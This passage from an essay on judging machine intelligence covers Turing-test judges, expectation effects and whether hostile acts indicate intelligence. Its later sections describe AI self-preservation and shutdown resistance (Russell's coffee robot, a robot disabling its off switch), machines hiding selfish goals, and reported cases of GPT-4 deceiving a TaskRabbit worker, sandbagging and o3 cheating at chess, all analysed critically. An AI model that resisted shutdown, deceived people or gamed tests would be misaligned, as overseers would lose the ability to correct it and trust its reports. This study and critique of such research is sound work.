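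These judges resemble Judge A, who thinks machines hardly ever write slang. Past experience may have supported their approach, because language had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games between people. People pretending to belong to a group usually give themselves away by getting its way of speaking slightly wrong. But language models are good at imitating how a group speaks, and this one had been prompted to write casually. In a 2025 test among rock climbers, a language model likewise used climbing slang fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

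Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who had used selfhood at least once were less sure of their final verdicts than those who had not, although selfhood led to more correct than incorrect assessments. All these comparisons need some caution, because the judges chose their own questions and the better judges may have preferred certain kinds. The two researchers who classified the reasons also initially disagreed on 39% of them.

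### What people hear about a machine beforehand

The Finnish judges already had their expectations, but experimenters can also create them. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and say whether they would recommend it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about its users, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. In every group, half the people talked to the same program based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to the same version of ELIZA.

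Afterwards, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring thought it was, and 79% of the neutral group thought it neutral. Only a minority of those warned that it was malicious believed this, 44% according to MIT News or 24% according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023). Those who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice more highly. Some participants may have repeated what the experimenters had told them, but since most people did not believe the warning, it seems that not all of them did.

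The expectations changed the conversations as well as the ratings. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and GPT-3 replied more warmly, so the conversation grew friendlier. When people expected malice, the conversation grew more negative. According to Scientific American, this did not happen with the simple rule-based chatbot. A judge talking to a language model can therefore help produce the behaviour she expected, and then count it as evidence that she was right. The two-judge example leaves out this effect because both judges read the same message.

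A later experiment asked people to rate intelligence, rather than caring or malice. For *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. A web page introduced the model with a name and scores for its abilities. The page was accurate for a third of the participants, described a better model than the one they were using for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. Before using the model, people who saw the better description rated its intelligence at an average of 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those who saw the worse one rated it at 4.79.

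After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people who expected too much had mostly used the weaker models. The quality of their work depended on the real model, not on the description. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not.

The paper probably misstates the order of its procedure when it puts the first questionnaire before the web page. In that order, the page could not have caused the first difference in ratings, yet a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. The rest of the paper also treats the ratings as a response to the page.

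General messages about AI can affect how people judge it, even if they don't then use it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion video raised these ratings, while the machine and tool videos did not change them. A second study with 604 people, nine months later, had the same result. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

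Attempts to create expectations can fail. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) describes a small study in which researchers introduced an AI to participants as either having or lacking a mind. The researchers checked participants' first impressions for signs of either view and found no difference between the two groups. Many people said they couldn't tell yet. Ratings of the AI's agency later rose by 0.52 points in one group and 0.22 in the other, a small difference compared with the variation among participants.

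### Writing down the criteria first

Judges can guard against some of these errors by writing down, before the test, which behaviours will count and how much. Judge A would have to record her belief that only 10% of machines write slang. Someone could then count how often current machines do, and correct her estimate before she judged anyone. The Finnish judges needed this kind of correction, and a few dozen labelled conversations might have provided it. But someone would have to repeat the count for each new machine, because a different prompt can reverse the result.

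Written criteria also make the AI effect visible. A judge who has said that a machine must solve a certain kind of problem can't quietly decide afterwards that the problem was easy. She may still discover a shortcut she hadn't thought of, and then she should change the criterion. She can do this honestly by publishing the verdict under the old criterion along with her reason for replacing it. The criterion must also be clear enough to apply. Hofstadter wrote in 1995 that we had a long way to go before a computer could produce "even a good joke", but two people who read the same joke may disagree about whether it is good.

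Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity from judges, or at least measuring what the judges expected. Hiding the name helps only if judges can't guess it from the model's style, and it doesn't change their beliefs about machines in general. The Finnish judges, for example, did not know which witness was the machine, but colloquial Finnish still misled them.

### Mixed juries and experts

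Putting judges with different expectations on the same jury to cancel their biases can hide useful information. Suppose Judge C knows that the machine in the slang example uses more slang than people do. She picks the witness who writes less slang, and she is right in 48% + 22% = 70% of games. If half the jury are judges like A and half are judges like C, the average is (30% + 70%) / 2 = 50%. The organisers would report that people can't distinguish the machine from a human, although half of the jury can. A mixed jury is still worth having, but the organisers should report each judge's results over many games as well as the average.

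Whether experts belong on the jury is less clear. Turing excluded them, which makes sense if the aim is to find out how machines strike the public, or if intelligence is response-dependent. But if the aim is to estimate how often a machine without intelligence would behave in a certain way, this leaves out the people most likely to know.

How well experts identify machines depends on what they are experts in. At the 1991 contest, people who knew computers could easily pick out the programs because they recognised ELIZA's tricks. The psychiatrists who failed to detect PARRY were experts on patients, not on programs. But technical knowledge does not make anyone immune to the ELIZA effect. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe attributing human traits to technology as an automatic response that even people with advanced technical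 expertise have. They found that research on language models increasingly uses anthropomorphic language. This is only weak evidence about what researchers believe, since an engineer may write that a model "thinks" simply to be brief.

A sensible test would have experts design the questions and estimate how easily a machine could answer them by a shortcut, and have other people ask them without knowing who is answering. The experts' knowledge would then affect how much each answer counts, but their opinion of machines could not affect how they interpret it.

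### Automated judges

A program can judge thousands of conversations by the same standard. For *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) asked various programs to identify the human witness in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original human judges had been right in 55% of these games. Among the language models, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in up to 78% and GPT-5.5 in up to 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, reached 89%.

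These programs did much better than the language models in the French study, which called almost every witness human. Their task was easier, since they were told that exactly one witness in each pair was a machine. The best programs were also newer than the models they were detecting, so their training text may have included some of those models' writing. Hager and colleagues do not know whether the programs would do as well against machines of their own generation.

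Automated judges have biases of their own. Persona prompts misled the language models just as they misled people:

| Judge | Correct, machine without persona | Correct, machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. It measures how closely the text resembles what a language model would probably write, not what the witness is like. But it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, whose replies come from hand-written rules and lack a language model's statistical patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general.

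Programs that grade work can be uneven too. Morabito and colleagues used GPT-5 to score their participants' work. Its scores agreed moderately with human raters' scores when participants had worked with Claude models (a correlation of 0.48), but hardly at all when they had worked with GPT models (0.18). The human raters did not agree closely with each other either, so it is unclear which scores were wrong.

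A good detector of machine-written text would help someone who wants to know whether a stranger online is a person, but it is much less useful for judging intelligence. GPTZero can recognise a machine's text without measuring how clever it is, so it would identify a brilliant machine as readily as a dull one.

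## Whether a hostile or domineering act would settle the matter

Many people have learned from films to expect an intelligent machine to turn on its makers. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills all but one of the crew after discovering that they plan to disconnect it. Someone with this expectation might dismiss the result of an imitation game but take a machine's attempt to seize control as proof of intelligence.

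### Three claims about domination

If an attempt to dominate is sufficient for intelligence, any machine that makes one is intelligent. If it is necessary, a machine that never makes one is not intelligent, however well it does everything else. If it is only strong evidence, seeing one should make us much more confident that the machine is intelligent, though we could still be wrong.

The claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine will seek control is easy to confuse with the claim that a machine that seeks control must be intelligent. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun write that the first claim has almost become a "natural law of science fiction", in which a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive, probably including ruling over us. If this were a law, seeking control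 would be necessary for that degree of intelligence but not sufficient, just as everyone with measles has a fever but many people with a fever have some other illness.

The claim that domination is necessary for intelligence is mostly a popular one. A typical example is in *The Artificial Intelligence Conundrum*, a thread that Devans99 started in 2019 on an online philosophy forum. A poster called Frank Apisa wrote that when AI arrives, it will do its best to end our dominance of the planet, "or it will NOT have come to actual fruition". He reasoned that an intelligent machine would see humanity as a danger to the planet, much as we see the Ebola virus as a danger to us. Another poster asked why a machine would care about the planet. Apisa had assumed that the machine would have a particular goal and then treated the lack of that goal as a lack of intelligence. By his standard, a machine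 that spent a century curing diseases and proving theorems without harming anyone would not be intelligent.

A domineering act is not enough to show intelligence, and hardly anyone claims that it is, though people who watch HAL kill the crew rarely doubt that it is intelligent. A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest and then takes all the food its foster parents bring. This is domineering behaviour, but nobody thinks the chick planned it.

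The claim about evidence is harder to dismiss, and its defenders can appeal to Lovelace, to recent theories about AI and to Turing himself.

### Disobedience and Lovelace's objection

A machine that defied an order would seem to refute Lovelace's claim that machines do only what we know how to order them to do, and we might conclude that it had begun to think for itself. She made the claim in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, in a passage that begins by warning against exaggerated ideas of what the Engine could do (reprinted in *Ada Lovelace*, 2012).

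Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew about, and that her remark did not rule out machines that think for themselves. He added that the Analytical Engine, as a universal computer, could in principle have imitated any digital machine that did originate something. He also questioned how original people are, since a person's "original work" may have grown out of what a teacher taught them.

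The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls Turing's better-known reply to Lovelace, about surprise, a peculiar way to translate her point about originating something. Surprise is easier to produce than originality. Turing himself wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that was thoroughly unpredictable but not intelligent. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they had not yet tried.

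Disobedience is weak evidence of intelligence until we know its cause. A machine may disobey because it is broken. Turing called mechanical or electrical faults that make a machine behave differently from its design "errors of functioning". For example, a lawnmower with a jammed steering cable can run over tulips its owner is trying to avoid.

A machine may also do something terrible because it is following its orders. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the spell that stops it. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves keep fetching water. The broom is still carrying out his first order, although it seems to be defying him. Its behaviour would answer Lovelace's objection only if it had disobeyed him.

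Disobedience would be more interesting from a machine that had a reason for it. Turing imagined a learning machine that obeys by drawing conclusions. It has stored as facts that its teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it infers that it should do its homework, and it is built to start once it draws that conclusion. If the machine learned from experience that the teacher is sometimes wrong, it would no longer draw the conclusion, and the homework would not start. From outside, this would look the same as a broken wire. To tell the two apart, the teacher could give the machine independent evidence that the homework is worth doing. A machine that had doubted its teacher might then start, while one with a broken wire still would not. The response to this evidence is a better indication of the machine's intelligence than the original refusal.

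### Control as a means to other goals

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful in pursuing them. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that forecasts the weather will both fail if someone switches them off, and both could do more with extra computers. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, quotes Omohundro's prediction that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise.

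If the thesis is right, a machine that plans well is more likely to seek control, whatever its goal. An observer could then suspect a plan without knowing its purpose. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* begins with an inference of this kind. You land on a distant planet and find a structure of giant metal pipes, with superconducting cables carrying high-voltage currents. You would guess that some intelligence built it, even without knowing what it is for. A machine that was quietly earning money, copying itself to other computers and protecting its power supply might justify a similar guess. But the evidence of intelligence in the pipes is how well the parts work together, and it would be just as strong if the structure were plainly harmless.

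Omohundro and Bostrom were predicting what advanced AI would do, not proposing hostile acts as a test of intelligence. Their argument gives a reason to expect intelligent machines to seek control, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often unintelligent machines would appear to do the same.

*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes a 1951 radio broadcast in which Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He said that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Gonçalves reads this as irony with a serious point, aimed largely at intellectuals who feared losing their positions.

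However seriously Turing meant it, he was describing a consequence of intelligence, not a way to recognise it. In the other broadcast, he considered machines that are more intelligent than us but remain subservient, perhaps because we turn off the power "at strategic moments", and he thought we would still feel greatly humbled. He therefore accepted that a machine could be more intelligent than us without dominating us.

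### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun argue that we link intelligence with domination because of our own history. Our primate ancestors were often violent, and intelligence helped them gain status and reproduce. But intelligence gives an animal only the means to pursue its goals, as horns and claws do. Natural selection supplied the goals of surviving and reproducing. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

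They suggest that if we had descended from orangutans or elephants, we might not see a link between intelligence and domination. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. Male elephants fight for dominance, since only the strongest can mate, but nobody thinks this makes them more intelligent than the females. These examples are good evidence that an intelligent animal need not be domineering, but they are less useful for predicting what AI will do, because an AI system could differ from elephants as much as it differs from us.

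Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might aim to cure malaria, count blades of grass or rule the world, and we could not infer which from its intelligence. Boudry (2025), in a popular essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, mentions an extreme case from a Douglas Adams novel, in which a talking cow bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. The cow converses well and understands exactly what will happen to it, but has no wish to survive. If such a creature is possible, intelligence does not require a bid for survival or control.

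Bostrom defends both orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The two are compatible because orthogonality is about final goals, which could be almost anything, while instrumental convergence is about means, which may often be the same. Two people may save money for completely different reasons, for example. The possibility of shared means makes Zador and LeCun's argument less reassuring, because even if no machine wanted control for its own sake, some might seek it to achieve another goal.

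### A coffee robot with no instincts

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this point with LeCun and Zador in 2019, in an online exchange that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If p is the probability that the human would switch it off, and nothing else can go wrong, its chances of fetching the coffee are:

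without pressing the button: 1 − p

after pressing the button: 1.

The robot does better by pressing the button whenever p is greater than zero. If p is 0.01, pressing raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%. Nothing in the model represents hatred, ambition or an instinct to survive.

Zador replied that pressing the button is best only because Russell left out the risks. People might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves. Suppose that pressing the button carries a probability r that someone stops the robot anyway. Then pressing is better only if

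1 − r > 1 − p, which means r < p.

If p is 0.01 and r is 0.05, the robot has a 99% chance of succeeding if it leaves the human alone and a 95% chance if it attacks, so it should leave the human alone. Zador also suggested that a very powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that we also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

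LeCun's main reply was that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. He said designers could include a large penalty for harming people, as carmakers include brakes. He also said the robot would have no reason to protect itself after it had delivered the coffee. Russell thought that designers often do choose bad objectives. He pointed out that Facebook had once used clicks to decide what to show people, and had changed this after finding it was the wrong objective.

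Boudry makes a similar case for safeguards in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. He says we should give machines goals that apply only while they are running and always give way to new instructions. He points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, even though it can't win without power. But a chess program can only choose moves. It has no information about the switch and can't stop anyone from using it, so its lack of resistance is weak evidence about machines that can act in the world.

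Another objection concerns goal preservation, one of the useful means on the list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal has not failed to take the means to any goal it still has. If this is correct, we have less reason to expect a capable machine to resist reprogramming, though it might still resist being switched off.

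The exchange did not settle how often real machines would seek control, but Russell showed that they could do so without a drive to dominate. His example also shows that choosing to attack can take very little intelligence. Russell's model already contains the probability of a shutdown and the effect of the button, so the robot only has to compare 0.99 with 1, which a pocket calculator can do. A robot in a real kitchen would have to discover that the woman by the door might switch it off, work out how to stop her and predict what would happen next. Doing all this without help would be much better evidence of intelligence than the attack itself.

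### Hostility from blind selection

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection could make machines selfish, as it did animals. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the traits that cause this difference. Hendrycks thinks competing AI systems will meet these conditions and that selection will favour the selfish ones.

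Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the conditions too. Breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from those that attack people. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, and expect it to favour selfishness only if the people in charge want selfish machines. They warn that a domesticated machine need not be safe, because an army might choose the most lethal one. They also agree with Hendrycks that if machines "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, blind selection could favour those best at avoiding shutdown.

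Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who study evolution and AI, find this too reassuring. Farmers select animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which hardly affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and our advantage in that ability lets us control other species. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess computers are now far stronger than any human player but no harder to control. This reply has the same weakness as his earlier chess example, because a better move on the board gives the computer no power outside the game.

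Both sides of the dispute accept that blind selection can produce ruthless behaviour in things that have no intelligence, and this matters more for judging intelligence than the dispute itself. When doctors treat an infection with antibiotics, the bacteria that happen to resist the drug survive and multiply. After many generations, it may look as if the bacteria have worked out how to evade the drug, although the process required no intelligence.

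The same thing can happen in a computer. In Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites evolved with about half as many, and they reproduced by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Boudry lists deception and arms races among the results of such simulations. If a program of this kind escaped and kept evading deletion, it would seem determined to survive, but this would be poor evidence of intelligence because the behaviour would probably come from a long history of selection.

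### How little it takes to look hostile

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described an even simpler aggressor in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. It is a small cart with two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each back wheel. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, and the motor turns faster when the sensor receives more light. In the "aggressive" vehicle, the wires cross, so each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side.

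Suppose that a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle and slightly to the left:

1. The left sensor receives more light than the right one. Say that their readings are 6 and 4.
2. Because the wires cross, the right wheel turns at speed 6 and the left wheel at speed 4.
3. The faster right wheel swings the vehicle to the left, towards the lamp.
4. As the vehicle gets closer, both readings rise, so both wheels speed up.
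5. Once the lamp is straight ahead, the readings are equal, and the vehicle drives into the lamp at high speed.

If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle turns and chases it. If the wires are uncrossed, so that the left sensor drives the left wheel, the vehicle turns away from the lamp and slows down as the light gets weaker, as if it felt safe again. Braitenberg called this version a coward. He used the word "love" for another version with uncrossed wires, in which light slows the motors, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it.

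None of these vehicles has a memory, a plan or any idea of what a lamp is. Braitenberg thought that people who see only the behaviour of such a machine will usually imagine something much more complicated inside it. We can easily correct this mistake by putting a sheet of glass in front of the lamp. The aggressive vehicle will drive into the glass and keep pushing, whereas an attacker with even a little intelligence would try to go round.

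People can see hostility even in simple moving shapes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Of the 34 students they asked to write down what happened, only one described it in purely geometrical terms. Nearly all the others told a story about people, often with the two triangles fighting over the disc. When Heider and Simmel asked another group what sort of person the large triangle was, many described it as aggressive or a bully.

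The students had some reason to see intelligence behind the large triangle's attacks, since Heider and Simmel had planned the movements, but that intelligence belonged to the film-makers. Someone who watches a threatening machine should likewise ask whether a person wrote the threat. People can also see hostility and intelligence in a machine's failings. Some judges, for example, took ELIZA for human because it was "so rude".

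### A Turing test for world domination

In *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us*, the computer scientist Peter McOwan (2015) asked what a Turing test for the skill of world domination would look like. He was writing about the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI decides to protect the Earth by wiping out humanity. Another version of the article, *Understanding Ultron*, has the subtitle "A Turing test for world domination".

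McOwan considered what a human would do to rule the world, then checked whether machines already did it. A ruler controls people's access to money, and lending software already determined who could borrow. A ruler gives orders and expects people to follow them, and shoppers were already expected to follow a self-service till's repeated instructions about the bagging area. A film villain also needs some desire to kill, and military robots could already identify targets, though a human still had to approve an attack.

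McOwan did not conclude that these machines were about to take over. They used different programming languages and incompatible data formats, and he saw no reason why they would start to cooperate without a lot of human help. Language models have since reduced this obstacle, because they can write programs that connect one system to another. But connecting a till to a bank's computer does not give either machine the goal of ruling people.

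These partly joking examples show a problem with using domination as a behavioural criterion. Each machine has power because people gave it that power. The bank decided to follow the software's advice, and the shop decided that customers must do what the till requires. Human rulers can get power the same way. Henry VI became king of England before he was nine months old, and officials governed in his name, so a test that measured only how many people someone controlled would have given him a very high score.

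A better version of McOwan's test would start the machine with no authority and watch how it tried to gain some. It might have to persuade people, make alliances, hide its intentions and change its plans when they failed. Success would be impressive, but the test would now measure persuasion and planning, and a harmless task such as organising a village fair could measure those just as well.

### Why peaceful behaviour shows nothing

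The absence of hostile acts is also poor evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, because a machine can be peaceful for many reasons unrelated to how intelligent it is. It may have no goal that taking control would serve, or its goal may end as soon as it finishes a task. Its developers may have trained it to be helpful, or given it no way to act outside a conversation. And if intelligence does not require autonomy, as Chen and colleagues argue, a machine that acts only when asked may still be intelligent.

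A hostile machine could also behave well while it waits. Boudry and Friederich consider a machine that understands which traits people are selecting for and hides its selfishness so that they will keep it. They point out that this explains only how selfishness might survive, because the machine must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. But if such a machine existed, its good behaviour would be a sign of its intelligence.

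An observer who sees only peaceful behaviour can't distinguish this machine from an intelligent one that is friendly, or from a toaster.

### Competence in hostile and kind acts

A comparison with invented numbers shows how much of the evidence comes from hostility and how much from competence. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a hospital's delivery robot is intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 4. One day the robot shoves a nurse away from its off switch. The observer thinks that an intelligent robot would do this with probability 0.02, perhaps because it wanted to keep working. An unintelligent one would do it with probability 0.01, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. The likelihood ratio is

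0.02 / 0.01 = 2.

The odds rise to 2 to 4, which raises the probability of intelligence from 20% to about 33%. The nurse has good reason to be alarmed, but the observer has learned fairly little about the robot's intelligence.

Now suppose that the robot has orders to take blood to an operating theatre. The lift is broken, someone has locked the usual door, and a flood has closed the other corridor. The designers did not foresee any of this. The robot finds a porter, explains what it needs, gets him to unlock the door and works out a new route to another lift. The observer thinks that an intelligent robot would succeed with probability 0.5 and an unintelligent one with probability 0.005. The ratio is

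0.5 / 0.005 = 100.

The odds rise to 100 to 4, or 25 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%.

Finally, suppose that the robot gets past the same obstacles in order to reach its off switch and disable it. To do this, it must both attempt a hostile act and have the skill to carry it out. If the earlier probabilities apply to each part, the ratio is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.005) = 200.

| What the robot does | Probability if intelligent | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | A 20% chance becomes |
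|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoves a nurse | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 33% |
| Does not shove a nurse | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| Gets past the obstacles to deliver blood | 0.5 | 0.005 | 100 | 96% |
| Gets past the obstacles to disable its off switch | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 200 | 98% |

In the last case, getting past the obstacles contributes a factor of 100 and the hostile purpose only a factor of 2. Even that factor of 2 does not depend on hostility. The robot that delivered blood was following orders, so its willingness to try was not evidence of whether it was intelligent. If it had decided to deliver the blood without orders, and an intelligent robot were also twice as likely as an unintelligent one to decide this, the total would again be 200.

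Someone who finds instrumental convergence convincing might say that an intelligent robot is ten times more likely to protect its off switch than assumed above. The ratio for the shove would then be 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, and the probability of intelligence would rise to about 83%. The shove would then be strong evidence, but its strength would depend on a theory about what intelligent machines want. The estimate would also be wrong if faulty robots often shoved people. The evidence from the obstacles does not require a theory about the robot's goals, though the observer still has to rule out remote control.

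People may nevertheless find the hostile robot more convincing than the helpful one. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe asked about a person's intentions, not a machine's intelligence. But if observers treat machines the same way, they will attribute the disabled switch to a plan and the delivered blood only to good programming, even though the robot solved the same problems in both cases.

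## How to interpret hostile acts by real AI systems

AI systems have threatened people with blackmail in experiments, and have broken into a real company's computers. To learn from such an act, an observer has to ask separately what the system was able to do (competence) and what it was trying to achieve (motive). Psychologists who study animals have had to separate these questions for more than a century, and they learned how to do so partly from their own mistakes.

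### A horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In the early 1900s, a Berlin schoolteacher called Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that answered questions by tapping a hoof. When asked to add two numbers, Hans tapped out the sum. A commission of 13 experts looked for trickery and found none. Von Osten believed he had taught the horse arithmetic.

Hans could answer correctly even when someone other than von Osten asked the question, which seemed to rule out secret signals. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that questioners were unknowingly giving away the answers. The Hinternet's *Horse Sense* explains that he varied whether the horse could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. According to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and the horse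 could see him, but only 6% when von Osten did not know the answer.

In one test, von Osten whispered a number in Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and the horse had to add them. Each man knew only his own number, so only the horse could have known the sum. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's result of 3 correct answers in 31 tests.

Hans the horse couldn't add, but he could see movements that 13 experts had missed. Questioners bent forward slightly to look at his hoof and raised their heads a tiny amount when the taps reached the right number, and Hans then stopped tapping. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst called his report a contribution to "experimental animal and human psychology", and the questioners' behaviour was indeed half of the explanation.

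Controls of this kind can also support a claim about an animal. Rico, a border collie, seemed to know the names of about 200 objects. Researchers in Leipzig put ten of the objects in one room while Rico waited in another with his owner, who then asked him to fetch two, one after the other. Rico could not see his owner while choosing. He brought the right object 37 times out of 40, whereas guessing would have been right about four times.

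### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His own dog, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony first lift the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then take many attempts to get quicker at it. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

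Morgan's canon is a useful starting point, but it doesn't show that the simpler explanation is true. Morgan later added that we may explain behaviour by a higher faculty if we have independent evidence that the animal has it. A tester can do better than either rule by finding a situation in which the simpler and higher explanations predict different behaviour, as Pfungst did.

The canon is also hard to apply to machines. Morgan ranked faculties roughly by the order in which he thought they had evolved, so copying a movement ranks below reasoning about it. A language model didn't evolve, and it learned from text written by people who could already reason. There is no agreed ranking of its processes from lower to higher.

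### The dispute over Nim's signing

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists tried to teach language to apes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the story as a warning. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs from Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who raised her like a child. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for it, or she may have made one sign for the water and another for the bird. We can't tell which from a single report.

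Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. Unlike the others, he systematically recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. He changed his mind when the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as Hans's questioners had. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" began "Give orange me give eat orange" and went on in the same way, with no grammar that Terrace could find. Nim might simply have learned that making lots of signs brought food sooner.

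After Terrace published these results in 1979, funding for ape language research collapsed. Other researchers objected that Nim had been a poor test case because he had dozens of teachers and had many of his lessons in a small, bare room. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager tested him again in the 1980s and found that he signed more spontaneously in relaxed conversation than in drills. So Terrace may have underestimated how much Nim could communicate, but the new results did not show that Nim could form sentences.

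### The argument about scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that research on AI "scheming" risks repeating the mistakes of ape language research. A system is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. They do not deny that AI systems could scheme, and they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

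Critics object first to the use of anecdotes as evidence. In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and had pretended to be blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website for the model, which could not browse the web, but people often retell the story as if the model had thought of all this alone. The prompts are not public, so outsiders don't know whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

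Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly in a test, researchers told models to answer questions on dangerous subjects wrongly, and the models did, as we would expect if models follow instructions. In other experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down. If it sometimes ignores the second, the result is reported as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose giving the model the same kind of conflict about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much over dessert, the original result is evidence of how it handles conflicting instructions in general, and not of anything special about shutdown.

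Summerfield and colleagues also object that researchers describe models in terms of beliefs and desires that the experiments did not test. One paper reported that models "often know when they are being evaluated", based on an experiment in which researchers asked models whether a given transcript came from a test. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers had good evidence that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But they also counted unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might instead have been playing badly.

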